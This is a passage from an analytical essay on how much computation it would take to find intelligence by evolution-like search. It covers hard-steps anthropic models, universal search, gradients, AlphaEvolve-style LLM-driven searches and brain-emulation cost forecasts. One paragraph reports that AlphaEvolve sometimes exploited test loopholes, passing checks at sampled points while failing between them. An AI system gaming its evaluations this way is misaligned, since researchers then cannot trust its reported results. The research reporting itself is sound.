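If each of n steps is unlikely to happen in the available time T, the probability density for completing them in order at a given set of times is about λ₁λ₂…λₙ, where λᵢ is the rate at which step i occurs. This does not depend on the times, so every possible sequence of times is about equally likely. Successful histories therefore look like n points dropped at random on a line of length T and numbered in order. On average, the points divide the line into n + 1 equal gaps, including one after the last point. The difficulty of the steps affects the chance of success, which is about λ₁λ₂…λₙTⁿ/n!, but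 has almost no effect on when the steps occur in successful histories.

The remaining habitable time therefore gives a clue to the number of hard steps. Estimates that Shulman and Bostrom use give the Earth about 1.1 billion more years, so people appeared roughly four-fifths of the way through a habitable period of about 5.5 billion years. The chance that all n steps finish in the first four-fifths is 0.8ⁿ:

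| Hard steps | Average gap (billion years) | Chance of finishing this early |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.75 | 80% |
| 4 | 1.1 | 41% |
| 7 | 0.69 | 21% |
| 20 | 0.26 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2 × 10^-10 |

Carter originally allowed only one or two hard steps because he assumed that the Earth would stay habitable for ten billion years, about twice its present age. The modern estimate is shorter, which allows for more hard steps, and Shulman suggests zero to seven.

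These figures are strong evidence against a history with hundreds of hard steps, but they put no upper limit on how hard any one step was. Four steps with a one-in-a-thousand chance each would leave the same pattern as four with a one-in-a-trillion chance each.

Timing also cannot reveal some kinds of luck. Shulman and Bostrom describe a case in which nervous systems evolve quickly on most planets, but the first design to appear takes over and usually cannot develop into human-level intelligence. Most planets would get stuck, but on the lucky ones intelligence would evolve with the same timing as if there had been no obstacle.

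### A hard step between apes and humans

The human and chimpanzee lines split about six million years ago, and Shulman and Bostrom infer that at most one hard step has happened since. If there were seven hard steps and the last produced humans, the chance that any of the other six also fell within those six million years is about 0.8%.

In the forum post *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor*, Ege Erdil suggests the stronger conclusion that the change from apes to humans was too fast to be a hard step, because hard steps should typically take hundreds of millions of years. This follows if only an ape could have taken the step, because the wait for it then began when apes appeared. If other kinds of animal could have taken it, the wait began much earlier, and it is not surprising that an ape was the one to take it.

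*Computation complexity of AGI design*, another forum post, describes how this might have happened. An improbable new mental mechanism appears in a chimpanzee-like ancestor, and ordinary selection then quickly improves the abilities that work with it. The argument would be weaker if the new mechanism had required another trait that evolved only shortly before it. The post's best candidate for such a prerequisite is hands, which it dates to about 100 million years ago, perhaps early enough for the argument to hold. Its author later called the post's treatment of selection effects "unforgivably oversimplified", but the scenario shows that timing alone cannot rule out one hard step shortly before humans evolved.

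### Waiting for oxygen

Carter could not see what would have delayed intelligence if it evolved easily, so he rejected that possibility. Geologists can suggest several causes for the delay. Mills, Macalady and colleagues propose in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) that there may have been no hard steps. They suggest instead that each stage of evolution was fairly likely once the Earth could support it, but that the right conditions took billions of years to develop.

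Five popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and differ by no more than a factor of two or three, which seems to fit Carter's model well.

That fit is weaker evidence than it looks. The model predicts equal gaps only on average, so the gaps in any single history should vary. Five points dropped at random into 5.5 billion years would typically leave gaps with a standard deviation of about 0.8 billion years. The standard deviation for the candidates is 0.2 to 0.4 billion years, so they are more regular than the model predicts. Some researchers have also used even spacing to choose candidates, so the regularity may partly reflect that choice.

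The usual reason for calling these steps improbable is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other explanations for this, including that earlier or parallel versions may have died out without leaving a trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* acquired its own photosynthetic structures 90 to 140 million years ago, long after the ancestors of plants did. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known. If they had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that photosynthetic structures had been acquired this way twice.

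The first success may also prevent a second. Early oxygen-producing bacteria could have outcompeted rivals before they had fully developed. The oxygen these bacteria released destroyed the chemical conditions in which life had begun, so new life could no longer start in the same way.

Oxygen could explain much of the timing too. Mills and colleagues estimate that people need air with at least 53 to 59% of today's oxygen level, which the Earth reached reliably only about 400 million years ago, 91% of the way through its history so far. Complex cells and animals need much less, but even they were probably impossible until about 2.2 billion years ago.

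The oxygen explanation cannot account for the timing of the first two candidate hard steps, which came before there was much oxygen. Researchers also disagree about whether low oxygen delayed the first animals. And the explanation works only if the rise in oxygen was likely, because an unlikely rise would itself be a hard step, in geology instead of biology. Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved Carter's model.

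Observations of other planets could help to show whether the hard step is the origin of life or oxygen-producing photosynthesis. If the origin of life is a hard step, gases produced by life should be rare on Earth-like planets. If life is common but oxygen-producing photosynthesis is a hard step, many of those planets should show signs of life, but few should have oxygen-rich air.

In *Life Without Hard Steps?*, Hanson replied that a model with roughly three to nine hard steps explains most of the facts he lists about life's history reasonably well. He accepts that fewer steps would be enough if some of the time was spent waiting for suitable conditions, so hard steps and waiting could both be part of the explanation. A computer search would not have to wait for an atmosphere to fill with oxygen, but it might have to repeat an unlikely biological discovery.

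### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Observers will always find that the abilities they needed evolved at least once among their own ancestors, but not necessarily that the same abilities evolved again in other animals. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop similar traits, therefore provides evidence of how hard these abilities are to evolve, which the selection effect does not distort in the same way.

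The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived at least 560 million years ago, was a tiny worm-like animal with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved large central nervous systems, good memories and tool use. Crows separated from the human line about 300 million years ago. One captive crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube, without any training. Elephants separated from the human line about 100 million years ago. Shulman and Bostrom cite a review that suggests elephants are comparable to non-human great apes in some abilities, including tool use and recognising themselves in a mirror.

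If evolving from a worm's nervous system to the intelligence of a crow or an elephant took extraordinary luck, it would be very surprising for this to have happened several times on one planet. Crows and elephants are therefore good evidence against an extremely improbable step in that range. Chimpanzees add little evidence, because they inherited much of their intelligence from an ancestor they share with humans.

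A hard step could still have come earlier. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. That ancestor may also have had some less visible feature that made large, flexible brains possible in both octopuses and humans. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but all of them use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, and animals with eyes share genes that their common ancestor already had.

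The intelligence of other animals does not rule out a hard step between them and humans, since no other living species has human-level intelligence. Their brains may work in ways that evolution could not easily extend, much as a chess program can beat any person without being a good starting point for general intelligence. But the absence of a second human-level species is weak evidence that the step is hard, because humans have driven many species extinct and now occupy the niche that a rival would need. Mills and colleagues raise the possibility that human-like intelligence evolved more than once among our close relatives, and that modern humans displaced the others. Researchers still dispute whether modern humans displaced the Neanderthals.

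How much a hard step in evolution matters to AI designers depends on where it occurred. A hard step in the origin of the living cell would be no obstacle, because designers do not need to reinvent the cell. A hard step in the evolution of neurons could be an obstacle, though designers can study and copy living neurons. A hard step between apes and humans would be more worrying, because it might involve the part of intelligence that engineers do not yet understand.

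Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the selection effect weakens the evolutionary argument but does not defeat it. SIA strongly supports the second premise. SSA gives mixed results but "perhaps moderate support", because convergent evolution and timing rule out many ways intelligence could have been hard to evolve. This is a reasonable reading of the biological evidence, but if even one hard step remains, the chance of intelligence evolving on a typical planet is almost unconstrained.

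### How much computation the correction adds

If intelligence evolves on a fraction p of planets, rerunning evolution from the start until it succeeds multiplies the expected computation by 1/p. In the discussion under Erdil's post, a commenter objected that many separate runs are much less useful than one longer run. The hard-steps model supports this, because the chance of completing n hard steps in a run of length T grows as Tⁿ. Making a run ten times longer therefore raises the chance of success tenfold if there is one hard step, but a millionfold if there are six.

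Erdil used this to estimate the correction. Hanson's model of expanding alien civilisations suggests roughly one for every 10^20 planets, so Erdil took 10^-20 as the chance of success on one planet. To make success likely, a run must then be longer by a factor of about

(10^20)^(1/n) = 10^(20/n).

Applied to Cotra's total, this gives:

| Hard steps | Extra computation | Corrected total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
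| None | None | 10^41 |
| 1 | 10^20 times | 10^61 |
| 2 | 10^10 times | 10^51 |
| 3 | 5 × 10^6 times | 5 × 10^47 |
| 6 | 2,000 times | 2 × 10^44 |
| 10 | 100 times | 10^43 |

Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Erdil's work as a correction of zero to six orders of magnitude, which would put the total between 10^41 and 10^47 FLOP. They note that the numbers depend heavily on Hanson's model, which has about six hard steps and plausibly between three and twelve. With only one or two hard steps, the correction would be well outside their range.

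The formula also assumes that all the hard steps are about equally difficult. Suppose there are two, with chances of 10^-2 and 10^-18. The formula gives a factor of 10^10, but a run 10^10 times longer would still have only about a one-in-100-million chance of completing the harder step. The run would have to be about 10^18 times longer. The formula therefore gives the smallest correction for a given chance of success. The timing of the steps cannot be used to work out how much larger the true correction is, because hard steps of very different difficulty produce the same pattern of timing.

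Running a search for longer does not make up for luck that comes only once, such as starting with a nervous system that can develop further. A search that began with the wrong kind of nervous system would have to start again, and the full factor of 1/p would apply to that part of the problem. But Cotra's total starts with the first neurons, so improbable steps before then add nothing if designers can supply what those steps produced. If intelligence has required no great luck since the first neurons, the correction could be zero even if life is extremely rare.

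## How much a designed search saves over blind trial and error

Shulman and Bostrom left open whether a designed search would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation compared with evolution. Colossus 2 would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in a year at its nominal peak. To repeat evolution within that year, a search would have to use about 13 orders of magnitude less computation than the smallest of Shulman and Bostrom's corrected totals for evolution, and about 23 less than the largest.

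### Trying every program

The crudest search tries every program, written as a string of bits, in turn. Each extra bit doubles the work, as in Baum's comparison. If testing a string took a single operation, the Colossus 2 data centre could test every 95-bit string, equivalent to about 12 characters of text, in a year. A thousand such data centres could test every string only about ten bits longer in the same time. At 300 bits there are about 2 × 10^90 strings, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

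Some programs also run forever, and no general method can identify all of them in advance. In 1973, Leonid Levin avoided this problem by running all programs side by side and giving each a share of the computing time. A blog post, *Universal Search* (2003), describes a simple version in which the first program on a list gets half the time, the second a quarter, the third an eighth, and so on. If the fastest program that solves the problem is number i on the list, the search takes at most 2^i times as long as that program would alone.

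Dividing the time by program length works far better than dividing it by position on the list. Levin's rule gives a program of length l bits a share of 2^−l, so a 20-bit program gets about a millionth of the time. The same program might be around the millionth on the list, and dividing by position would then give it only one part in 2^1,000,000.

Chedid (2017), in *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems*, sets out the steps. The search begins with a small time budget t, runs each program for t × 2^−l steps and checks any output. If nothing has worked, it doubles t and starts again. No program may be the beginning of another, which guarantees that the shares add up to at most one, so a round takes no more than t steps. All the earlier rounds together take less time than the last. If the winning program needs s steps, including the check, Chedid's limit on the total is

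2^(l+1) × s.

The search doubles its budget each time, so the last budget can be up to twice what the winning program needed. A safer limit is therefore 2^(l+2) × s steps. Even at half that limit, finding a 100-bit program (l = 100) that needs a million steps (s = 10^6) could take 2.5 × 10^36 steps, or 54 million years on Colossus 2.

One general method comes within a constant factor of the best specialised solver for any task, which *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (2025) presents as a surprising result. The factor depends only on the length of the solver's program, not on the size of the problem, but it grows exponentially with that length.

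Universal search is faster if the solution can be written in fewer bits. Chedid describes a 1985 proposal by Ray Solomonoff to build new programs out of references to earlier solutions. Suppose a 1,000-bit program consists of five routines from a library of 1,024. Each reference takes ten bits, so the program shrinks to 50 bits and the slowdown factor falls from about 2^1000 to 2^50. *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver* reports experiments in which reusing earlier solutions made universal search 1,000 times faster, about the same as removing ten bits from the program. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, instead gave short codes to a few powerful instructions chosen for the type of problem. Both methods rely on knowledge from an earlier search or a person.

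### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

In 1997, David Wolpert and William Macready proved that no search method that avoids testing the same candidate twice is better than any other such method when performance is averaged over every possible fitness function, with equal weight for each. These results are the best-known "no free lunch" theorems.

If a coin toss decides whether each candidate scores 0 or 1, the scores of the candidates already tested give no information about the rest, so no rule for choosing the next candidate can improve the odds. Hill climbing, random guessing and deliberately moving towards lower scores all do equally well.

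Almost all possible fitness functions are as irregular as a table of random scores. For 100-bit candidates, such a table would have 2^100 entries, too many to store. Any function that a programmer can write in a page of code belongs to a tiny and unusually regular minority, and on these functions some search methods can be much better than others.

Regularity does not guarantee a fast search, though. A function that gives one point for the correct 100-bit password and zero for anything else is very short to write, but it gives a searcher no clue whether a wrong guess is close. The theorems therefore don't settle how hard it is to find intelligence by search. Showing that it can be found quickly would require showing that the problem has structure a search can use.

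The forum post *Computation complexity of AGI design* conjectures that a designed search saves nothing, or too little, over blind trial and error, and that the time needed to find highly intelligent programs grows exponentially with their length. One commenter replied that a problem can be exponentially hard in general but manageable at the sizes that matter in practice, and the post's author agreed. Another argued that brute force is the best method only if bad solutions contain no information about where better ones are, which is rarely true of real problems. Neither the conjecture nor the replies include measurements.

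### Cumulative selection

Evolution is much faster than exhaustive search when partial success counts. Take a target string of 100 bits. If only a perfect match scores, finding it can take up to 2^100, or about 10^30, trials. Now suppose the score is the number of correct bits, and the search flips one bit at random each time, keeping the change if the score rises. A random starting string has about 50 wrong bits. The expected number of trials is

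100 × (1/50 + 1/49 + … + 1/2 + 1) ≈ 450.

The physicist David MacKay used the same kind of score to calculate how fast natural selection can accumulate information. In his model, a genome has G bits, and its fitness is the number of correct bits. Only the fitter half of each generation's offspring survive. Without sex, new variation comes only from mutation. Once most bits are correct, most mutations are harmful, and the population gains at most about one correct bit per generation.

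In sexual reproduction, offspring combine bits from two parents. On average they are as fit as their parents, but their fitness varies by something like √G, so removing the less fit half can add around √G correct bits per generation. Shulman and Bostrom cite MacKay's results as upper limits for a simple case in which the effects of different genes add up.

The human genome holds 6 × 10^9 bits, and a random genome of that size would already have half of them right. In MacKay's model, correcting the other half would take about three billion generations without sex, at one bit per generation, but only about 200,000 generations with sex. Neither figure estimates how long human evolution should have taken, because real genes interact and much of the genome may not need to be correct.

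The size of the genome limits how much of the brain's design it can contain. Spread over 10^14 synapses, its 6 × 10^9 bits come to less than a ten-thousandth of a bit each, so the genome cannot list the brain's connections. It must encode rules for growth and learning, and experience has to supply the rest. But the genome's 0.8 gigabytes measure the result of the search, not the effort needed to find it. A 100-bit password fits in 13 bytes, yet finding it by blind trial and error could take up to 2^100 guesses.

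A programmer could also avoid some of natural selection's inefficiencies. Shulman and Bostrom point out that evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and does not use statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. A population can also get stuck on a design that no small change improves. A programmer could notice this and allow more exploration, or replace a single hard test with a series of gradually harder ones.

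### When evolution can reach a good design

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant tried to identify what evolution can achieve with realistic numbers of organisms and generations. In the model in his 2009 paper *Evolvability*, selection acts only on an organism's average performance over many situations. A class of functions is evolvable if the resources needed to get close to the best one grow polynomially with the problem's size n, for example as n² or n³ instead of 2^n.

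Valiant showed that some simple rules, such as "respond only if all of these signals are present", are evolvable when every combination of input signals is equally common. A parity rule, "respond if an odd number of these signals are present", is not evolvable. A rule that uses even one wrong signal is right exactly half the time, no better than a rule with every signal wrong, so selection cannot favour organisms that are getting closer to the correct rule. A learner who sees each situation together with the correct response could find the rule quickly by solving a set of linear equations.

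Interactions between genes can cause a different difficulty. In the NK model, a genome has N genes, and how much each contributes depends on K others. Kaznatcheev (2013), in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, proved that when K is at least 2, there are cases in which every path of improving mutations from some starting points takes exponentially many steps to reach a local peak, a genome that no single mutation can improve. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no evolutionary process of any kind can reach a local peak quickly in all these cases.

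These are worst cases, and they show little about how often real genes interact in this way. *Representing fitness landscapes by valued constraints* (2019) considers interactions in which one gene's state determines whether a mutation in another is helpful or harmful. It proves that if a diagram of these interactions has no loops, evolution reaches a local peak in a small number of steps, whichever improving mutations happen first.

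The same paper describes Kaznatcheev's 2019 conclusion that a population can go on improving indefinitely if it cannot reach a peak in any feasible time. Human intelligence does not have to be a peak, so a proof that peaks are hard to reach would not show that intelligence is hard to reach. Nobody knows the shape of the fitness landscape between simple brains and intelligent ones, which researchers would need to know to apply these theorems to how much computing power AI would need.

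### What a gradient adds

Testing a mutation produces one number, the new score, however many parameters the candidate has. If the score changes smoothly with the parameters, a program can calculate its gradient, which gives the slope of the score for every parameter. Measuring these slopes by trial would mean changing each of the n parameters separately and rerunning the model each time. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for neural networks, works backwards through the calculation and finds all n slopes with about as much computation as two extra runs.

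Suppose one run of a model takes 2n FLOP, the error depends only on the distance between the current parameters and the best ones, and we want to halve that distance. The gradient lies along the line between the current and best parameters, so a single step of the right length is enough. That step takes about 6n FLOP.

A random mutation in a space of many dimensions is almost entirely sideways. In the 1970s, Ingo Rechenberg calculated that even with the best size of mutation, each trial reduces the distance by an average of only about 0.2/n of its current value. Halving the distance therefore takes about

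n × ln 2 ÷ 0.2 ≈ 3.5n trials,

or 7n² FLOP at 2n FLOP per trial.

| Parameters | Trials by mutation | FLOP by mutation | FLOP by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^3 | 3,500 | 7 × 10^6 | 6 × 10^3 |
| 10^6 | 3.5 × 10^6 | 7 × 10^12 | 6 × 10^6 |
| 10^9 | 3.5 × 10^9 | 7 × 10^18 | 6 × 10^9 |

The saving grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The example favours gradients, because real error surfaces are steeper in some directions than others and gradient descent needs many steps to cross them. Mutation may also do better than it does in the table if only a few combinations of parameters matter. No gradient exists for a change such as adding a line of code or a new type of neuron.

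### Two measured comparisons

Salimans, Ho and colleagues at OpenAI tested a modern form of mutation in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017). Their program made many randomly altered copies of a neural network, scored each one, and moved the parameters towards the copies that did best. On 51 Atari games, it beat the published results of a gradient-based method on 23 and did worse on 28. It needed about three times as much playing time but roughly the same computation, because it skipped backpropagation. On the harder simulated-robot tasks, it needed up to ten times as much data as a gradient-based method.

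A difference of three to ten times is much smaller than the factors in the table because the gradient-based methods in this comparison also relied on trial and error. A program cannot differentiate a video game, so reinforcement learning has to estimate how to change the network by trying random actions and seeing which ones lead to higher scores. Gradients give their full advantage only when the error itself is differentiable, as when a network learns to predict the next word of a text.

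The computing needed for architecture search, which looks for good neural network designs, fell much faster. In an early large example from 2016, Zoph and Le's system proposed 12,800 designs for an image classifier, and they trained every one, which took 800 GPUs about 28 days. Two years later, Pham, Guan and colleagues let all the candidates share one set of trained weights instead of training each design from scratch. Their search found a design of similar accuracy in less than half a day on one GPU. This reduced the computing from 22,400 GPU-days to about 0.45, a factor of roughly 50,000, ignoring differences between the GPUs.

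Most of that saving came from reducing the computation each test needed, but some came from researchers narrowing the search themselves. By 2018, they were searching for a small module to repeat throughout the network, built from components they already knew worked well. Li and Talwalkar found in 2019 that random search with shared weights did about as well as the more elaborate methods, which suggests that much of the skill had gone into choosing the space of designs.

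### Language models as a source of mutations

Since 2023, researchers have run evolutionary searches in which a language model proposes the changes. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's version. The system picks a promising program from a database and sends it to a language model with other earlier programs and their scores. The model suggests edits, an evaluator runs the edited program, and the database stores the result. Most random changes would break the code, but a language model usually proposes changes that at least make sense.

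AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Volker Strassen's 1969 method takes 49, and nobody had improved on it for this case in 56 years. AlphaEvolve needed 15 successive mutations to produce the search program that found the 48-multiplication method. On more than 50 problems in mathematics, AlphaEvolve matched the best known construction in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

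AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples from a language model, while its predecessor, FunSearch, needed millions. Needing a thousandth as many samples doesn't necessarily reduce the total computing time, because researchers can test each candidate for longer when there are fewer. FunSearch allowed up to 20 minutes on one processor for each candidate, so a million candidates could take 330,000 hours. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours for each, so 5,000 candidates could take 500,000 compute-hours.

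Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. They estimate that searching among programs that construct a mathematical object can require thousands or even millions of times fewer candidates than searching among the objects directly. But each candidate takes far more computation to produce, and brute force was hard to beat when candidates could be tested very quickly. They therefore usually had AlphaEvolve evolve programs that search for good objects. One such program might try millions of objects in 100 seconds, so 1,000 programs could test billions.

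Georgiev and colleagues beat the best published result on one fairly easy problem for a few dollars in language model fees. Their small model needed about twice as many calls as a model that cost 15 to 30 times more per token. On a harder problem, the small model failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Mixing the two models sometimes worked better than using the expensive one alone. An example configuration in Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* gives a Flash model 90% of the weight and a Pro model 10%.

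Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, used this kind of search to improve a coding agent, a program that lets a language model read, edit and run code. The agent modified its own code, and the researchers kept an archive of every version that could still edit a codebase. They first tested each new version on ten tasks, then ran longer tests on only the more promising versions. After 80 iterations, the agent's score on SWE-bench, a test based on real software problems, had risen from 20% to 50%. The search improved the tools and procedures around the language model, while the model itself stayed the same.

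*Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (Li, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to look for algorithms that can play many different games from the rules alone. The search evolved general procedures for exploring moves alongside heuristics for each game. The researchers scored each procedure against a standard one that used the same heuristics, so a weak procedure could not get credit for good heuristics. The resulting algorithms ranked at or near the top against 15 established ones, including on games that the search had not used.

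Open successors to AlphaEvolve have reduced the cost of such searches. *CodeEvolve* (2025) reports results at least as good as AlphaEvolve's on five of nine benchmarks. *TurboEvolve* (2026) used 73% fewer model calls than OpenEvolve, an earlier open system, and cost 71% less, a factor of about three and a half. Both systems tested the same number of programs, 800 on mathematical tasks and 100 on tasks that call for fast GPU code. According to *FrugalEvo* (2026), other recent methods have focused on improving performance over a fixed number of iterations rather than per unit of cost.

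### The test and the knowledge behind it

All these searches depend on a fast automatic test. Novikov and colleagues exclude problems that require manual experiments, so their examples come from mathematics and computing. The test also has to measure the right thing. Georgiev and colleagues found that the system sometimes exploited loopholes. For example, if a test checked only certain points to see whether a function was positive, a candidate could pass while being negative between them.

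The choice of score also affects how well a search works. One problem asks for an arrangement of cylinders in which every pair touches. Counting the touching pairs would give no credit for a near miss, so Georgiev and colleagues scored the distances between the cylinders instead, and the search became faster and more successful. Similarly, a password is easier to find when each guess returns the number of correct bits than when it returns only whether the whole password is correct.

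People supply much of this guidance. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months finding the constraints and scores that would lead AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. A small hint can also make a large difference. In one geometry problem, AlphaEvolve found only weak constructions until the researchers told it that a much better size was possible. It then improved immediately and eventually matched the best known result.

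The language model's own knowledge has a computing cost as well. DeepSeek trained the base model for DeepSeek-R1 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Training takes about 6 FLOP for each active parameter and token, so the total was roughly

6 × 37 × 10^9 × 14.8 × 10^12 ≈ 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If the finished model proposes 5,000 candidates and processes 25,000 tokens for each, it uses about 10^19 FLOP, some 350,000 times less than its training took. One model can serve many searches, so it is reasonable to count only a small part of the training computation toward each. But an estimate of the computation needed to find intelligence from scratch has to include all of it. People also wrote the training text, so the search begins with knowledge that took human brains a long time to produce.

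### How much of the saving carries over

| Comparison | Measured or estimated saving | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Universal search with and without reuse of earlier solutions | 1,000 times | Series of related programming tasks |
| Architecture search, 2016 and 2018 | 50,000 times less GPU time | Image classifiers |
| FunSearch and AlphaEvolve | About 1,000 times fewer samples | Mathematics and algorithms |
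| Search among objects and among programs | Thousands to millions of times fewer candidates | Mathematical constructions |
| OpenEvolve and TurboEvolve | 3.5 times lower cost | Mathematics and fast code |

The demonstrated savings are mostly between three and six orders of magnitude, well short of the 13 to 23 needed to repeat evolution in a year on Colossus 2. Multiplying them together would be a mistake because they come from different problems, some count candidates while others count computing time, and each compares two methods that people designed rather than using natural selection as the baseline.

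Testing one candidate by running a mind for thirty years at 10^15 FLOP/s would take about 10^24 FLOP. If a search for general intelligence needed only 5,000 candidates, as AlphaEvolve might for a problem in mathematics, the total would be 5 × 10^27 FLOP, which would take Colossus 2 five or six weeks. But such a small number of candidates depends on a language model that can already propose roughly the right kind of answer, and on a score that rises with partial success. Nobody has a reliable automatic score for general intelligence. Georgiev and colleagues consider AlphaEvolve good at finding results already within reach of existing mathematics and probably the wrong tool for problems that need deep new ideas.

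Gradient descent offers the largest possible saving, perhaps a factor of a billion or more for a model with billions of parameters. But we cannot simply divide evolution's computation by that factor, because evolution found a genome of less than a gigabyte that builds a brain able to learn. Learning within a lifetime, rather than mutation, then sets the strength of each synapse. Gradient descent replaces only this learning, so people or another search must still find the design of the learner.

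## When computing, scanning and model fitting could allow emulation

Emulation doesn't require a search for a design, because researchers copy an existing brain. They need a computer fast enough to run the model, a scan of a brain, and the right settings for the model's neurons and synapses. Forecasters have mostly focused on the computer.

### From a computing requirement to a date

Suppose the computing power that a fixed budget buys grows tenfold every D years. The budget will cover a given requirement in the year

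start + D × log₁₀(required FLOP/s ÷ FLOP/s the budget buys at the start).

If a budget buys 10^13 FLOP/s in 2008 and emulation requires 10^18 FLOP/s, the gap is five orders of magnitude. If D is five years per order of magnitude, the wait is 25 years, until 2033.

Because of the logarithm, a tenfold error in the requirement moves this date by only five years. Sandberg and Bostrom gave this as a reason not to worry about exact numbers. An error in D matters more because it lengthens or shortens the whole wait. If D were ten years, the date would be 2058.

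### The roadmap's forecasts

Sandberg and Bostrom used two trends to forecast when a $1 million computer could run a human brain in real time. One trend came from the prices of ordinary computers:

FLOP/s per dollar = 2.33 × 10^6 × 10^((year − 2007)/6.36).

The other came from supercomputers:

FLOP/s per dollar = 1.026 × 10^7 × 10^((year − 2008)/3.7).

They gave 2042 on the slower trend and 2019 on the faster one for a spiking network, and 2068 and 2033 for an electrophysiology model. They concluded that full human emulation should be possible before mid-century if electrophysiology is detailed enough.

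The slower formula reproduces its dates. In 2007, $1 million bought 2.33 × 10^12 FLOP/s, which is 5.63 orders of magnitude short of 10^18. Each order of magnitude takes 6.36 years, so $1 million would buy 10^18 FLOP/s after 35.8 years, in late 2042.

The faster formula doesn't give the table's dates of 2019 for 10^18 FLOP/s and 2033 for 10^22. In 2008, $1 million bought about 10^13 FLOP/s at supercomputer prices, so the formula implies that a $1 million machine should reach 10^18 FLOP/s in 2026 and 10^22 in 2041. Getting the table's dates requires starting from 10^15 FLOP/s, the speed of Roadrunner, a supercomputer at Los Alamos that cost about $100 million. Those dates therefore apply to a machine that costs a hundred times as much as the table states.

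The table below also includes the corrected requirement for a spiking network, 10^19 FLOP/s, and the better-supported reading of the electrophysiology estimate, 10^21.

| Model | FLOP/s | $1 million, ordinary computers | $1 million, supercomputer prices | $100 million, supercomputer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spiking network, published | 10^18 | 2042 | 2026 | 2019 |
| Spiking network, corrected | 10^19 | 2049 | 2030 | 2022 |
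| Electrophysiology, other reading | 10^21 | 2061 | 2037 | 2030 |
| Electrophysiology, published | 10^22 | 2068 | 2041 | 2033 |

The slip also invalidates Sandberg and Bostrom's rule for a "Manhattan project" with a billion dollars to spend, which is to subtract 11.1 years from the supercomputer dates. The rule would put a real-time spiking network in 2008, but a billion dollars that year would have bought ten Roadrunners, or 10^16 FLOP/s, a hundredth of the published requirement.

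### What 10^18 FLOP/s has cost

At 64-bit precision, the fast trend did not last. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to pass 10^18 FLOP/s on the standard supercomputer benchmark, at a cost of around $600 million. The fast formula implies that $600 million should have bought about 4 × 10^19 FLOP/s that year. FLOP/s per dollar rose about 180-fold in the 14 years between Roadrunner and Frontier, or tenfold every 6.2 years before adjusting for inflation, which is close to the slow trend.

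The speed record has followed a similar pattern. LineShine is about 2,100 times as fast as Roadrunner was 18 years earlier, a tenfold gain every 5.4 years. If speed had grown tenfold every 3.7 years, the fastest machine would now be about 35 times as fast as LineShine.

The forecast was much more accurate for low-precision computing. Nvidia's V100 chip, released in 2017, cost about $10,000. Ten thousand of them would have supplied 10^18 FLOP/s at 16 bits for $100 million, not counting the rest of the machine, so the 2019 date was about right for that budget. By 2023, a thousand H100s could supply the same computing power for about $30 million, at roughly $30,000 each.

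A $1 million budget still fell far short, buying about 33 H100s with a combined peak of 3.3 × 10^16 FLOP/s. The low-precision figures also make the forecast look better than it was, because a brain model cannot use much of a chip's peak speed.

A large project could now afford the chips for a human-scale spiking network. The 2025 survey's estimate for such a network comes to 12,500 to 37,500 H100s, mainly to hold the synapses in memory. At $30,000 each, they would cost about $400 million to $1.1 billion. Existing data centres have many more chips, but nobody has the scan or the fitted model needed for an emulation.

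### What it costs to map a brain

To map a brain's wiring, researchers usually cut preserved tissue into very thin slices, photograph them with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron from one image to the next. The software may break one neuron into pieces or join two together, and either mistake puts false connections into the map. People then proofread the tracing to correct these mistakes.

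Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars, and that recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron. The cost per neuron fell by a factor of 165 in roughly 40 years, or tenfold every 18 years.

Mouse neurons are larger and have more branches than fruit fly neurons. Schons reports that proofreading a fruit fly neuron takes 20 to 30 minutes, while a mouse neuron can take 40 hours or more. He estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron. To map a whole brain for a billion dollars, the full cost per neuron would have to fall to about $10 for a mouse and $0.01 for a human. At the historical average rate of decline, going from $100 to $0.01 per neuron would take about 70 years, so a human map by mid-century would require much faster progress.

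Some recent progress has been much faster. Schons describes a 2023 report from the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, on what it would take to map a mouse brain:

| Item | Wellcome estimate for a mouse |
|---|---|
| Imaging | $200 to $300 million |
| Proofreading | $7 to $21 billion |
| Microscopes | 20, running for about five years |
| Data | about 500 petabytes |
| Total time | up to 17 years |

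Proofreading made up more than 95% of the cost. PATHFINDER, a tool from Google Research, has since cut the human work by a factor of about 80. It uses a neural network trained on thousands of checked neurons to reject joins that would produce an implausible shape. That reduction would bring the cost of proofreading to between $90 million and $260 million, about the same as the cost of imaging.

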